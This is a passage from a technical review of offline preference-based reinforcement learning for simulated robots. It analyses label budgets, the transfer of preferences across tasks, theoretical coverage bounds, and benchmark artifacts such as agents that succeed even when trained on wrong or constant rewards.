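The two sets differ in both segment length and segment reuse, but the earlier walker experiment, which varied segment length, helps to separate these effects. Yang and colleagues seem to have cut new segments for each pair in that experiment, and shortening them to 25 steps did not lower the average score. The walker averaged 776 with those short segments but 699 when the same number of pairs came from only 400 of them, so the loss probably came from having fewer distinct segments. Most of the loss was on flipping, where the score fell from 758 to 563. The 776 comes from only three runs, so the size of the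 difference is uncertain.

Reusing clips limits how much information the answers can add. If a scripted teacher makes no mistakes and never declares a tie, its answers about 400 clips all follow from one ranking of those clips, like a single long LiRE list. Specifying that ranking takes about 2,900 bits, although the clips form 79,800 possible pairs. In CPL's largest test, a consistent ranking of 2,500 clips would take about 24,600 bits, less than 1% of the number of labels (3.1 million). The extra pairs may still make training easier, but most of them contain no new information about what the labeller wants.

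Repeated comparisons are less redundant when people answer them, because people make mistakes and a second comparison of a clip can correct the first. With a fixed number of answers, a designer must choose between checking the same clips again and showing people more of the recordings. The walker results favour showing more of the recordings, but they come from a teacher whose answers did not need checking.

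### What happens with fewer labels

Yang and colleagues also tested fewer pairs, using the short-segment set. On the quadruped, using 200 pairs instead of 2,000 lowered the average by about 10%, from 826 to roughly 740. That is still well above the 619 scored by Agarwal and colleagues' proto successor measure (PSM), which computes its task vector from 10,000 true rewards.

On the walker, FB-PbRL scored slightly below PSM with fewer than 500 pairs, though it stayed within 10% of it. Its lead was small even with all 2,000 pairs, when it scored 699 to PSM's 689. PSM is also a lenient standard for this robot, since plain FB with true rewards outscored FB-PbRL even when FB-PbRL used all 2,000 pairs.

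These results show that a few hundred answers can be enough, but cutting the answers tenfold may not reduce the footage nearly as much. If the 200 pairs were drawn at random from the same 400 segments, they would still include about 250 segments, or nearly two-thirds of the footage. The experiment mainly tests how many questions to ask about a given collection of clips, and gives less evidence about how small that collection can be.

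With few labels, results also varied more between runs, and performance gradually fell late in training. Without the true reward, a designer wouldn't know when to stop training and might end up with a worse policy than the best one from earlier in the run.

The published curves start from the fine-tuned scores, so they don't show how well the frozen search works with fewer labels. The frozen search has far fewer numbers to fit, but 200 answers would still provide at most two bits for each component of the walker's task vector.

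### What ten answers can convey

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, so ten answers carry at most ten bits and have only 1,024 possible combinations. Apart from random variation in training, an algorithm that receives ten answers can therefore produce at most 1,024 different policies, however it chooses the questions. Allowing ties raises this limit to 59,049. Predictable answers carry less information. If the model correctly gives one answer a 90% chance, learning the actual answer provides 0.47 bits on average, and ten such answers provide fewer than five.

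Ten bits may be enough to pick out behaviour from recordings that already show how to do the task, although they can't describe how a robot arm should move to hit a nail. OPRIDE's robot-arm datasets each have 1,000 recordings. Yang and colleagues made 50 with a program that performs the task, adding some noise to its actions, and the other 950 with a variant that takes random actions 80% of the time. Choosing one recording out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. If the recordings fell into 20 recognisable groups of 50, choosing the group with the good ones would take only 4.3 bits.

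How much of those ten bits is useful depends on which pairs are compared. In OPRIDE's ablation, choosing the ten pairs by disagreement between value estimates instead of at random raised the average score from 58 to 83. The algorithm used the recordings to identify which answers could change its policy, which required no extra labels.

Pretraining also reduces how much must be learned from labels, as in FB-PbRL. However, ten comparisons constrain a 100-dimensional task vector in at most ten directions. OPRIDE's results with ten queries therefore don't imply that a pretrained representation would work with ten labels, especially since FB-PbRL chooses its pairs at random. Choosing the pairs actively might reduce the number of labels FB-PbRL needs.

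### How good are the ten-query policies?

The OPRIDE study reports scores for seven methods on the same ten robot-arm tasks. The averages below are calculated from the individual task scores. Each method appears to have had ten answers per task.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| OPRL | 30 |
| Preference Transformer | 31 |
| IPL | 56 |
| CPL | 57 |
| Information-directed reward learning | 57 |
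| LiRE | 61 |
| OPRIDE | 67 |

The paper prints an average of 65.3 for OPRIDE, but OPRIDE's task scores average 67.3. Information-directed reward learning also chooses questions for what they reveal about the best policy, but its calculation is more complicated than OPRIDE's. IPL and CPL have no rule of their own for choosing questions, yet they came within about ten points of OPRIDE. Good questions help, but these results suggest that learning from the answers in a different way can provide much of the same advantage.

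OPRL's low score is partly due to how the experiment ran it. Yang and colleagues gave each of its seven networks one random query, then ran three rounds with one active query each. Since the total was ten, seven of the queries must have been random and only three active. Three queries are too few to test active querying well, and OPRL was designed for larger budgets.

OPRIDE had a smaller lead on six AntMaze datasets, where it averaged 57, compared with 53 for information-directed reward learning and 50 for Preference Transformer. Its scores ranged from 88 in the simplest maze to about 22 in one of the largest.

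More questions still help on some tasks. This table shows OPRIDE's scores on four robot-arm tasks as the number of queries increases:

| Queries | Hammer | Coffee push | Disassemble | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 57 | 27 | 51 |
| 20 | 76 | 55 | 31 | 77 |
| 30 | 79 | 59 | 36 | 83 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 38 | 84 |

For pushing a coffee cup, ten answers were nearly as good as 100. For hammering and pushing, going from ten answers to 20 added about 25 points, which was worth the few extra minutes. On the disassembly task, the score was only 38 even with 100 answers, so something else, such as the recordings or the policy learner, probably limits it more than the number of answers does.

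It is less clear how much the first ten answers contributed. Yang and colleagues trained the same offline learner with a reward of zero at every step, which requires no labels. This zero-reward learner averaged 37 on seven tasks, against 60 for OPRIDE. Ten answers raised the score from 29 to 79 for sweeping and from 8 to 59 for coffee pushing, but only from 57.5 to 59.1 for pushing.

The zero-reward score of 57.5 for pushing is hard to reconcile with the table. With no reward, every advantage in IQL is zero, so the policy imitates the recordings. The paper also labels its one-query results as imitation, but the one-query score for pushing is 1. If the zero-reward result is right, the apparent jump from 1 to 51 after ten answers is not due to the answers. The two experiments may have differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

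Asking so few questions takes more computing time. OPRIDE trains its value functions for $10{,}000 \times c$ steps before choosing the $c$-th question, which adds up to 550,000 steps for ten questions and would add up to about 50 million for 100. Training for ten questions takes only about an hour in total, but the labeller has to wait between questions.

The ten-query results also come from a scripted teacher. Yang and colleagues tested human feedback on five Atari games, asking 15 people for 50 comparisons each per game, or 750 per game if the answers were pooled. OPRIDE scored highest on all five games, for example 257 on Breakout against 154 for the next best method. This supports OPRIDE's way of choosing questions but doesn't show that ten human answers are enough.

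### Using labels from other tasks

All these budgets are for a single task. If people's preferences overlap across tasks, a robot that has already learned a few tasks from comparisons might need fewer comparisons to learn the next. For example, people may generally favour robot arms that move directly and grip steadily.

Few-shot preference learning (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trains a reward model on many tasks to find starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new one. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as needing thousands of labels for each of about ten earlier tasks, then hundreds to thousands for the new task. Elsewhere, the paper puts the earlier labels at roughly 10,000 altogether. Even with only 10,000 earlier labels, reducing the labels for each new task from 2,000 to 500 would save labels overall only from the seventh new task onwards.

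PEARL, a later method, copies preference labels from an old task to a new one without asking anyone about the new task. To do this, it has to match clips from the two tasks, but the positions of, say, a drawer and a window have no common scale. It therefore compares distances *within* each task, using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Suppose clips A and B from the old task are 1 unit apart and both are 5 units from clip C. In the new task, X and Y are 1 unit apart and both are 5 units from Z. The method matches C with Z, and A and B with X and Y. If people preferred C to A and B, it infers that Z is better than X and Y.

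PEARL measures these distances on raw states and actions, so a change in the robot's movements can disrupt the matching. It also requires both tasks to have the same number of state and action variables, which usually rules out transfer between different robots.

### PrefO2O

PrefO2O does the matching in a learned space instead. Wang and colleagues collected 100 human comparisons for each earlier task, usually for two or three tasks. They use these labels to train three components together:

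1. An encoder turns each clip into a vector. Its input layer is specific to the task, so robots can have different numbers of joints, but the later layers are shared.
2. A second encoder takes the difference between the vectors of two clips and compresses it into a *preference vector*. The training losses require this vector to predict which clip people chose, and keep the average and spread of the vectors similar across tasks.
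3. A reward model scores the clip vectors and learns from the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

On the new task, the agent starts practising with the learned reward model. The algorithm pairs clips of the agent's attempts and matches their preference vectors with those from the earlier tasks. It then labels each new pair by a weighted vote of its matches. For example, a new pair might match three old pairs, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If people chose the first clip in the two closest matches and the second clip in the other, the vote is 90% for the first clip. The algorithm uses these inferred labels to train the reward model further while the agent practises.

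Because some matches will be wrong, each label also gets a confidence weight, equal to the winning share of the vote multiplied by $e^{-D/\bar D}$. Here $D$ measures how poorly the frozen second encoder and its decoder reproduce the new pair, and $\bar D$ is the average error on old pairs. With a 90% vote, a new pair gets a weight of 0.33 if its error is $\bar D$ and 0.12 if its error is $2\bar D$. The algorithm starts mainly with familiar pairs and gradually adds less familiar ones.

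The matching step might reverse every label and still fit as well as the correct match. Swapping the two clips in a pair reverses the sign of the difference between their vectors. If the preference vectors also reverse, the whole collection may look much the same in mirror image, and mirroring doesn't change the distances that the matching relies on. The distances alone therefore don't rule out a full reversal, but it may seldom happen, since the learned space need not be symmetrical and Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O's inferred labels were more accurate than those of its rivals.

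Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on seven robot-arm tasks and on making the walker walk, with five runs each. It beat PEARL, few-shot preference learning, and a method in which a vision-language model compares the clips. They also report that it matched or exceeded agents trained with true rewards or with scripted labels on the new task. The agents with true rewards started from scratch, while PrefO2O began with a trained encoder and reward model, so its advantage may be mainly that it learns faster. When the labels came from a different robot, its performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. With labels from only one earlier task, its performance depended on how similar that task was to the new one.

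The comparison with few-shot preference learning is less informative. That method received 100 labels for each earlier task and another 100 human labels for the new one, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it was designed for roughly 10,000 labels from ten tasks. Its poor result shows that it doesn't work well with very few labels, but is only weak evidence of how it performs with the amount of data it was built for.

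With no labels from the new task, it is also unclear where the new goal comes from. Comparisons of a robot closing a drawer may show that people like smooth, direct movements, but not whether someone wants the next door opened or closed. Transfer can work if the tasks share a recognisable form, such as moving an object towards a target that appears in the robot's observations. The walker test also favours transfer, because the labels came from standing and running. In this benchmark, a walker that runs forward also earns full reward for walking, so a preference for running is nearly enough. Labels from earlier tasks couldn't be used to distinguish two people who wanted opposite things from the same robot in the same room, so at least one new comparison would be necessary.

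PrefO2O also isn't an offline method, because it acts in the new task throughout training. The original form of PEARL transfers labels offline, but Wang and colleagues gave it their own online learner for the comparison. Their results therefore don't show how well either method would transfer preferences if the agent had only recordings of the new task.

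## What the recorded data must contain

*Coverage* is how well data represent the states and actions that a good policy would visit. In offline preference learning, the offline dataset must cover good behaviour for the agent to learn it, and the labelled pairs must cover enough differences between behaviours for the agent to tell which one is good. Collecting more recordings or more comparisons can't make up for gaps in the other.

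### Each kind of coverage can fail alone

Suppose people want the walker to run forwards, and the reward is a weighted sum of torso height and forward speed. In one dataset, the walker stands, falls, and shuffles forwards and backwards, and people have compared hundreds of clips. Their labels show that height and forward speed are both good, so the learned reward would score a run correctly. But no recording contains the torques for running, so the agent learns to shuffle forwards quickly instead.

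A second dataset contains plenty of running both forwards and backwards, but every labelled pair compares standing with lying on the floor. These labels determine the weight on height but not the weight on speed. The agent could learn to run in either direction from this data, but nothing in the labels favours running forwards. Labelling a few comparisons of forward and backward running would fix this, while the first dataset needs new recordings.

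A dataset can contain every action and still not be enough to identify the task. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* with an example that amounts to a robot pressing a red or a green button twice. Half the recordings show red then green, and half show green then red. One possible task gives a reward of 1 for each red press, and another gives 1 for each green press. Every recording has a return of exactly 1 under both tasks, so people are equally likely to prefer either recording in a comparison, and more comparisons don't help tell the tasks apart. The best policy presses red twice for one task and green twice for the other, for a return of 2. Any policy's returns on the two tasks add up to 2, so it falls at least 1 short of the best return on one of them.

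The example depends on people comparing whole episodes. If they compared single presses, one consistent answer would reveal the task. Most practical methods cut episodes into clips, which may be one reason they work better than the theory suggests. OPRL's robot learned to orbit from short clips, although no recording contained a full lap.

### Two measures of coverage

Theorists measure coverage by how much more often the best policy $\pi^*$ does something than the recordings show it. The ratio can apply to single steps or to whole episodes $\tau$:

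$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_\tau \frac{d^{\pi^*}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the best policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the same probability in the recordings. If the best policy always presses red and the recordings show red half the time, $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2. However, $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite because no recording shows red twice.

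The two numbers can differ greatly even when the recordings contain the best episode. If a recorded agent picks a button at random at each of 20 steps, $C_{\text{step}}$ is still 2, but $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

### Guarantees based on whole episodes

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that an episode's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$, and that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their learner is pessimistic about the reward, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights close to the best fit. As Zhan and colleagues restate the result, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of a target policy needs a number of pairs of order

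$$N \sim \frac{C_{\text{lin}}^2\, e^{4BR}\, d \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_{\text{lin}} = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\tau_{\text{target}}) - \phi(\tau_{\text{ref}})\right] \right\rVert_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$$

$B$ and $R$ are the largest allowed lengths of $\theta$ and $\phi$, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the two clips in a labelled pair differ along each feature, and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a reference policy, such as the one that produced the recorded data.

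Suppose the target policy runs one unit faster than the reference at the same torso height, and that differences in speed and height are uncorrelated across the labelled pairs. If the squared speed difference in these pairs averages 1, $C_{\text{lin}}$ is 1. If it averages 0.01, $C_{\text{lin}}$ is 10 and the learner needs 100 times as many pairs. If it is zero, as when people only compare standing with lying down, no number of pairs is enough. The pairs don't need to vary in height here, because the two policies have the same torso height.

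The exponential factor is 55 when $BR$ is 1 and 485 million when it is 5. When two clips are far apart, the answer is nearly certain, so it carries little information about how far apart they are.

Zhan and colleagues extend the guarantee to general reward functions, including neural networks, and to unknown dynamics. They assume that the true reward and dynamics are among the candidates, that returns lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and that the chance of a preference is a known increasing function of the difference in return. Their learner applies the same pessimism to the rewards and dynamics that fit the data, and picks the policy with the best worst-case lead over a reference policy. The reference cancels the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. With high probability, the loss in expected return is at most

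$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2 \log(\mathcal N_r/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; H r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_P^2 \log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $c$ is a constant, $\kappa$ plays the role of the exponential factor, and $\mathcal N_r$ and $\mathcal N_P$ measure the variety of candidate rewards and dynamics.

Each term corresponds to one kind of coverage. $C_r$ measures how inaccurate a reward that fits the labelled pairs can be on the target policy, and with a suitable reference it is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$. $C_P$ measures how inaccurate dynamics that fit the recordings can be in predicting what the target policy will encounter. Both terms contain the same $N$ because the learner fits the dynamics to the labelled episodes. Adding unlabelled recordings would reduce the second term but not the first.

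Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) aim for a guarantee with a more practical algorithm that trains the policy against an adversary. They still assume that the true reward is among the candidates and that $C_{\text{traj}}$ is finite. They cite the lower bound from the button example and conclude that offline preference learning is strictly harder than offline learning with rewards, where coverage of single steps is enough.

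Zhan and colleagues show that if labellers compare two *actions* in the same state by their long-term value, the data need to cover only the states that the best policy visits, its actions there, and the alternatives to those actions, rather than whole episodes. However, the labeller must know the consequences of each action, as under the regret model. Recordings also rarely show two actions from the same state, so labellers would often have to judge an action that nobody had tried.

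### A guarantee based on single steps

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first study episodes that each come with one noisy score for the total reward. With $n$ such episodes, the leading term of the error is

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $C$ is the single-step ratio $C_{\text{step}}$. If the best policy spends 90% of its time in a posture that fills 9% of the recordings at each step, the ratio for that posture is 10, and the largest such ratio over all states, actions and steps is $C$. A dataset with ten times the $C$ needs ten times as many labels for the same error.

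For preference pairs, Ren and Xie prove the same leading dependence on $H$, $C$ and $n$, multiplied by constants from the comparison model. These constants may be large for long episodes, for the same reason that $\kappa$ is. The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the value networks can represent the algorithm's updates for any candidate reward.

This result doesn't apply to Zhan and colleagues' button example, where $C$ is only 2 and learning is impossible. Ren and Xie assume that a single policy produced the recordings and that its choices depended only on the current state and step, whereas in the button example the second press depends on the first. Under Ren and Xie's assumption, recordings with red half the time at each step would show red twice in a quarter of episodes and green twice in another quarter, and comparing those would reveal the task.

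Real logs often break the assumption as well. If two controllers produced the recordings, the early actions in an episode help to predict the later ones, because they indicate which controller was running. For instance, OPRIDE's robot-arm recordings came from two programs, and the exploration recordings used for FB-PbRL came from an agent that was learning as it explored. The guarantee doesn't cover such mixtures, although learning from them may still work.

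The rate is also too pessimistic to explain practical results. With 200-step episodes, $C = 2$ and 2,000 labels, the leading term is about 1,265, while the return can't exceed 200. Reducing the term to 20 would take 8 million labels, even ignoring the hidden constants. For scored episodes, Ren and Xie prove that some problems require this dependence on $H$ and $n$. Their hard case is a chain in which every step has its own unknown reward. A walker's reward is much easier to learn because similar postures earn similar amounts at any point in an episode.

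Their guarantee also depends on an episode's reward being the sum of the rewards for its steps. Suppose instead that people score an episode 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the agent must maximise the chance of a perfect episode. Ren and Xie prove that the number of scored episodes needed can then grow as $2^H$, even with $C$ at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 episodes to bring the expected loss below 1/8 in the worst case. People who reject a long clip for one mistake may therefore give much less useful answers than people who weigh the whole clip.

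### Testing FB-PbRL's error bound

Yang and colleagues give a bound for the test-time variant of FB-PbRL, with a task vector of length $d$. They assume Bradley–Terry labels, a reward that is exactly linear in $B$, and pretrained policies that lose at most $\varepsilon_{FB}$ on any reward. For any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they state that the loss in value is of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_D)+\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{|D|}+\lambda} \;+\; \varepsilon_{FB}$$

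$|D|$ is the number of pairs, and $\Sigma_D$ is the covariance matrix of the differences between the two clips' embeddings in each pair. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much these differences vary in the direction where they vary least.

The printed formula can't be right. Anyone may choose $\lambda$, and as $\lambda$ grows the first term shrinks towards zero, even with a single labelled pair. The proof sketch instead supports a square root over the denominator, which changes the first term to

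$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)/|D|+\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_D)+\lambda}}$$

A huge $\lambda$ now brings the term to 1 regardless of the labels. Because the proof assumes a bound on the length of the reward weights, an error of that order is possible without learning anything. The labels improve on it only if $\lambda_{\min}$ exceeds $d\log(1/\delta)/|D|$. For the walker, with 100 dimensions, 2,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, that threshold is 0.15, ignoring hidden constants.

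Yang and colleagues don't report $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_D)$. If it were as low as 0.0001, the threshold they used to check $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$, the corrected bound would need about 3 million pairs to be informative.

The bound is always uninformative when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. For example, ten pairs leave at least 90 of the walker's 100 directions without variation, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero. The bound therefore can't explain success with very few labels. The smallest numbers of comparisons reported for FB-PbRL are 100 human ones for the pen and 200 scripted ones for the quadruped, both more than the 50 dimensions of the task vector. But those results come from the fine-tuned variant, which the bound does not cover.

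Yang and colleagues bound the reward error at every possible state, which requires variation in every direction. A bound based on Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's $C_{\text{lin}}$ might explain more, because $C_{\text{lin}}$ concerns only the direction in which the target policy differs from the reference. If ten well-chosen comparisons cover that direction, the other 90 may not matter, provided the learner is pessimistic, which FB-PbRL's search is not.

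The other kind of coverage is implicit in the term $\varepsilon_{FB}$, which relies on pretraining having produced a good policy for every reward, including a reward for reaching a place that rarely appears in the recordings.

### The room that the robot could not reach

FB-PbRL's worst result is for a goal in an area that the recordings rarely cover. In PointMass, the robot starts in the top left of four rooms and must reach the centre of one of them. Yang and colleagues' map of visited states shows that the exploration algorithm that produced the recordings spent most of its time near the start and rarely reached the bottom right. The table gives the scores for each goal.

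| Goal | Fine-tuned, preferences | Frozen, preferences | Frozen, true rewards | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 926.6 | 70.2 | 489.7 | 558.1 |
| Top right | 597.8 | 77.8 | 761.2 | 399.7 |
| Bottom left | 752.8 | 116.7 | 107.2 | 338.8 |
| Bottom right | 6.2 | 11.7 | 236.1 | 53.2 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the bottom-right failure mainly to the uneven recordings, and partly to short clips that give little sense of direction. The second explanation doesn't fit the score of 6.2, which came from 200-step clips. With 25-step clips, the fine-tuned variant scored higher on this goal, at 51.4, though with a standard deviation of 60.4.

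At least part of the failure comes from the labels or from how FB-PbRL uses them, and not just from the uneven recordings. With true rewards, the frozen networks averaged 236.1 on the same goal, with a standard deviation of 171.9. Results varied widely between runs, but the recordings evidently contained enough for some policies to reach the goal. OPRL also did better with preferences from the same recordings, although it could choose its pairs and may have received more of them.

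Random sampling of pairs is a likely cause, because places that are rare in the recordings will also be rare in the labeled pairs. If one clip in 1,000 gets near the bottom-right goal, about four of the 2,000 pairs will include such a clip. Most of the other labels will rank two clips that earn almost nothing, since the scripted teacher in the maze had to pick a winner however small the difference. Those labels can pull the task vector in directions that have little to do with the goal. Calculating the task vector from true rewards is less vulnerable to this, because steps that earn nothing don't affect the result and a few rewarded steps can be enough to set the right direction.

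A simple experiment could separate the two causes by keeping the recordings and the number of pairs fixed, but including a clip from the bottom-right room in half the pairs. A large improvement in the score would mean that the labels had been the main limit. If the score stayed near zero, the recordings or the pretrained networks would be the more likely causes.

### Comparing simulated clips

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to get informative pairs. Its method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the recordings and uses it to simulate new behaviour. People then compare the simulated clips. Sim-OPRL chooses queries optimistically, favouring behaviour that might be the best. When it evaluates policies, its estimates are pessimistic for anything far from the recorded data.

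This would fix the problem in the button example, because the recordings show what each button does. The model can simulate two red presses and two green presses, even though neither sequence occurs in the data. People who want red will usually prefer the red clip, so a few answers are enough to identify the task. In PointMass, the model might join recorded stretches into many trips to the bottom-right room and so supply the comparisons that random sampling missed.

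The experiments in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* include standard offline benchmarks and a simulation of patients with sepsis. Sim-OPRL consistently achieved better returns than OPRL with far fewer queries. In a medical setting, Sim-OPRL also avoids the need for anyone to judge the records of real patients. An online method did even better with fewer samples because it could collect new experience and correct its model while learning the preferences.

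Sim-OPRL can't correct its model in that way. If no recording shows the walker running, any simulation of it running is a guess, and a person might prefer a clip in which the legs move in ways the real machine can't. Pessimism can stop the agent from relying on that clip, but it can't supply the torques missing from the recordings. Pace and colleagues' guarantee depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy.

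Long simulations make this harder, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next. If every step had a 1% chance of a serious error, about 61% of 50-step clips would have none, but only 13% of 200-step clips. Short simulated clips are more reliable, but they may end before the behaviour people care about happens.

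## What the benchmark scores show

Any preference learner can fail when the recorded data leaves out the wanted behaviour. The data can also be so good that the comparisons hardly matter, and a high score on such a dataset is weak evidence of how well a method learned what people want.

### When a constant reward is enough

Shin and colleagues checked how common this is in D4RL, a popular collection of offline reinforcement learning datasets. They used advantage-weighted regression to train policies on 17 of the datasets, first with the true rewards, then with every reward set to zero, and then with every reward set to the dataset's average. The table shows six of the results. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy.

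| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Maze, medium size | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On the cheetah's medium data, removing all information about the task lowered the score by less than 3%. In the maze, where the recorded robot travelled between random places, removing it produced policies that did worse than random movement. Shin and colleagues kept only the five datasets where policies trained with uninformative rewards did at least 20% worse on their measure. The cheetah's random dataset barely met this threshold, at 20.0%. The 2021 workshop version of their paper used a threshold of 25%.

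With a zero reward, advantage-weighted regression and IQL both become plain imitation. If a method scores the same with the zero reward as with the true one, the true reward gave no improvement over imitation.

A positive constant reward can carry more information than a reward of zero. On the hopper's random data, training with the average reward at every step scored 130, while training with zero scored 29. This is likely because hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a positive constant rewards the robot for every step it stays up. Staying up is a large part of the hopper's task, and the constant conveys it without any preference comparisons.

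Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance if the recordings show only experts. Their scores illustrate this poorly. The cheetah policies trained on expert data scored around 500 with any of the three rewards, while those trained on medium data scored around 4,000. The expert-data scores seem to have been similar because the policy learner failed with all three rewards. The published table also covers only one of the four algorithms they tested.

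Datasets like these can't separate good preference methods from bad ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, OPRL's five ways of choosing queries scored between 94 and 103 on the medium cheetah dataset, and a constant reward scored 97 or 98. In the medium-sized maze, the five ways scored between 44 and 86 and a constant reward scored below zero, so at least the differences there reflect what the agent learned from the labels.

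### The survival instinct

Imitation explains why a policy trained on a useless reward can match the recorded behaviour, but not why it sometimes does better. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, and gave many of them zero rewards, random rewards or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On several hopper and walker datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards did much better than both the recorded behaviour and plain imitation. A few beat policies trained on the true reward.

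Li and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic. They penalise actions that lead away from the recorded data, so the agent in effect maximises whatever reward it has while staying where there are data. Li and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. Second, the recordings are biased. If a log stops when the walker falls, the agent can stay within the data for long only by remaining upright.

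Suppose the reversed reward gives −1 for every step of walking. With a discount of 0.99, walking forever has a value of −100. Falling leads to states that no recording contains. Suppose a pessimistic learner values those states at −1,000. Falling after ten steps then has a value of −914, so the agent keeps walking even though it gets a negative reward at every step.

This depends on how the learner treats the fall. If it counted the fall as the end of the episode, with no further reward or penalty, falling after ten steps would be worth −9.6 and would be the better choice. Li and colleagues removed those endings from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards. Their reversed-reward results therefore show what pessimism can do, but they are a less reliable guide to what training on the original files would produce.

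The bias varies a lot between datasets. In the hopper's medium data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The replay datasets mix many policies and contain several ways to survive, and wrong rewards generally did worse there than the true reward. All cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. In most cases there, wrong rewards at best roughly matched imitation. IQL isn't explicitly pessimistic, but in practice it was sometimes pessimistic enough to do well with wrong rewards, and it was more robust than conservative Q-learning.

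Li and colleagues found a similar bias in 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. They treated successful recordings as lasting forever, while failures timed out after 500 steps. With all three wrong rewards, two of the algorithms generally matched or beat imitation. IQL's success rate fell gradually as the rewards became more misleading.

They suggest measuring the bias by training on all three wrong rewards and comparing the worst result with the best known return $\hat J^\star$:

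$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\left(\hat J^\star - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\ 0\right)}$$

If the best return is 100 and training on the worst wrong reward still gives a return of 80, the estimate is 5. A score of 85 with preferences is then weak evidence that the method learned from them, because it is only 5 points above what a wrong reward achieves. If training on the wrong reward gives 20 instead, the estimate is 1.25 and the same score is strong evidence.

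Much of the evidence for OPPO, IPL and DTR comes from hopper, walker and cheetah datasets of this kind. The comparisons within those studies are still informative, since all the methods trained on the same recordings. But a method can also score higher by staying closer to good recordings, without learning more from the labels.

The survival instinct could be useful to designers of preference methods. Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step with a safety cost and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on what was left. The algorithms did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, except on circling tasks, where safety costs stayed high. Removing a clip from the dataset is a cruder way to guide the agent than comparing it with another clip, but the agent avoids the removed behaviour even if its reward is wrong.

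### Sixteen tasks with exploratory recordings

Yang and colleagues, who developed FB-PbRL, chose the DeepMind Control Suite over D4RL to avoid this problem. Every recorded episode has the same length, and the recordings come from an agent that explored without a task, so neither an episode's length nor the typical recorded behaviour should reveal the task. They compared FB-PbRL with five earlier preference methods on four tasks in each of four domains, and the table gives the averages.

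| | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | CLARIFY | LiRE | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 276 | 272 | 313 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 248 | 254 | 249 | 233 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 631 | 603 | 379 | 847 |
| PointMass | 16 | 24 | 338 | 318 | 102 | 571 |
| All 16 tasks | 193 | 273 | 375 | 360 | 257 | 701 |

The cheetah figure for OPPO is the average of its four task scores. Yang and colleagues print 200.9, which those scores don't support.

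The fine-tuned variant had the highest score on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was the bottom-right room of the maze, where it scored 6 and CLARIFY had the highest score, at only 78.

Without fine-tuning, FB-PbRL's advantage is much less consistent. The frozen variant averaged 422 over all tasks, ahead of OPRL's 375. In the maze, however, it scored 69.1 against OPRL's 337.5, and CLARIFY and LiRE beat it there too. It also scored below OPRL on two of the four quadruped tasks, standing (886 to 918) and jumping (658 to 728). For navigation without fine-tuning, these scores give no general reason to prefer FB-PbRL to a plain reward model.

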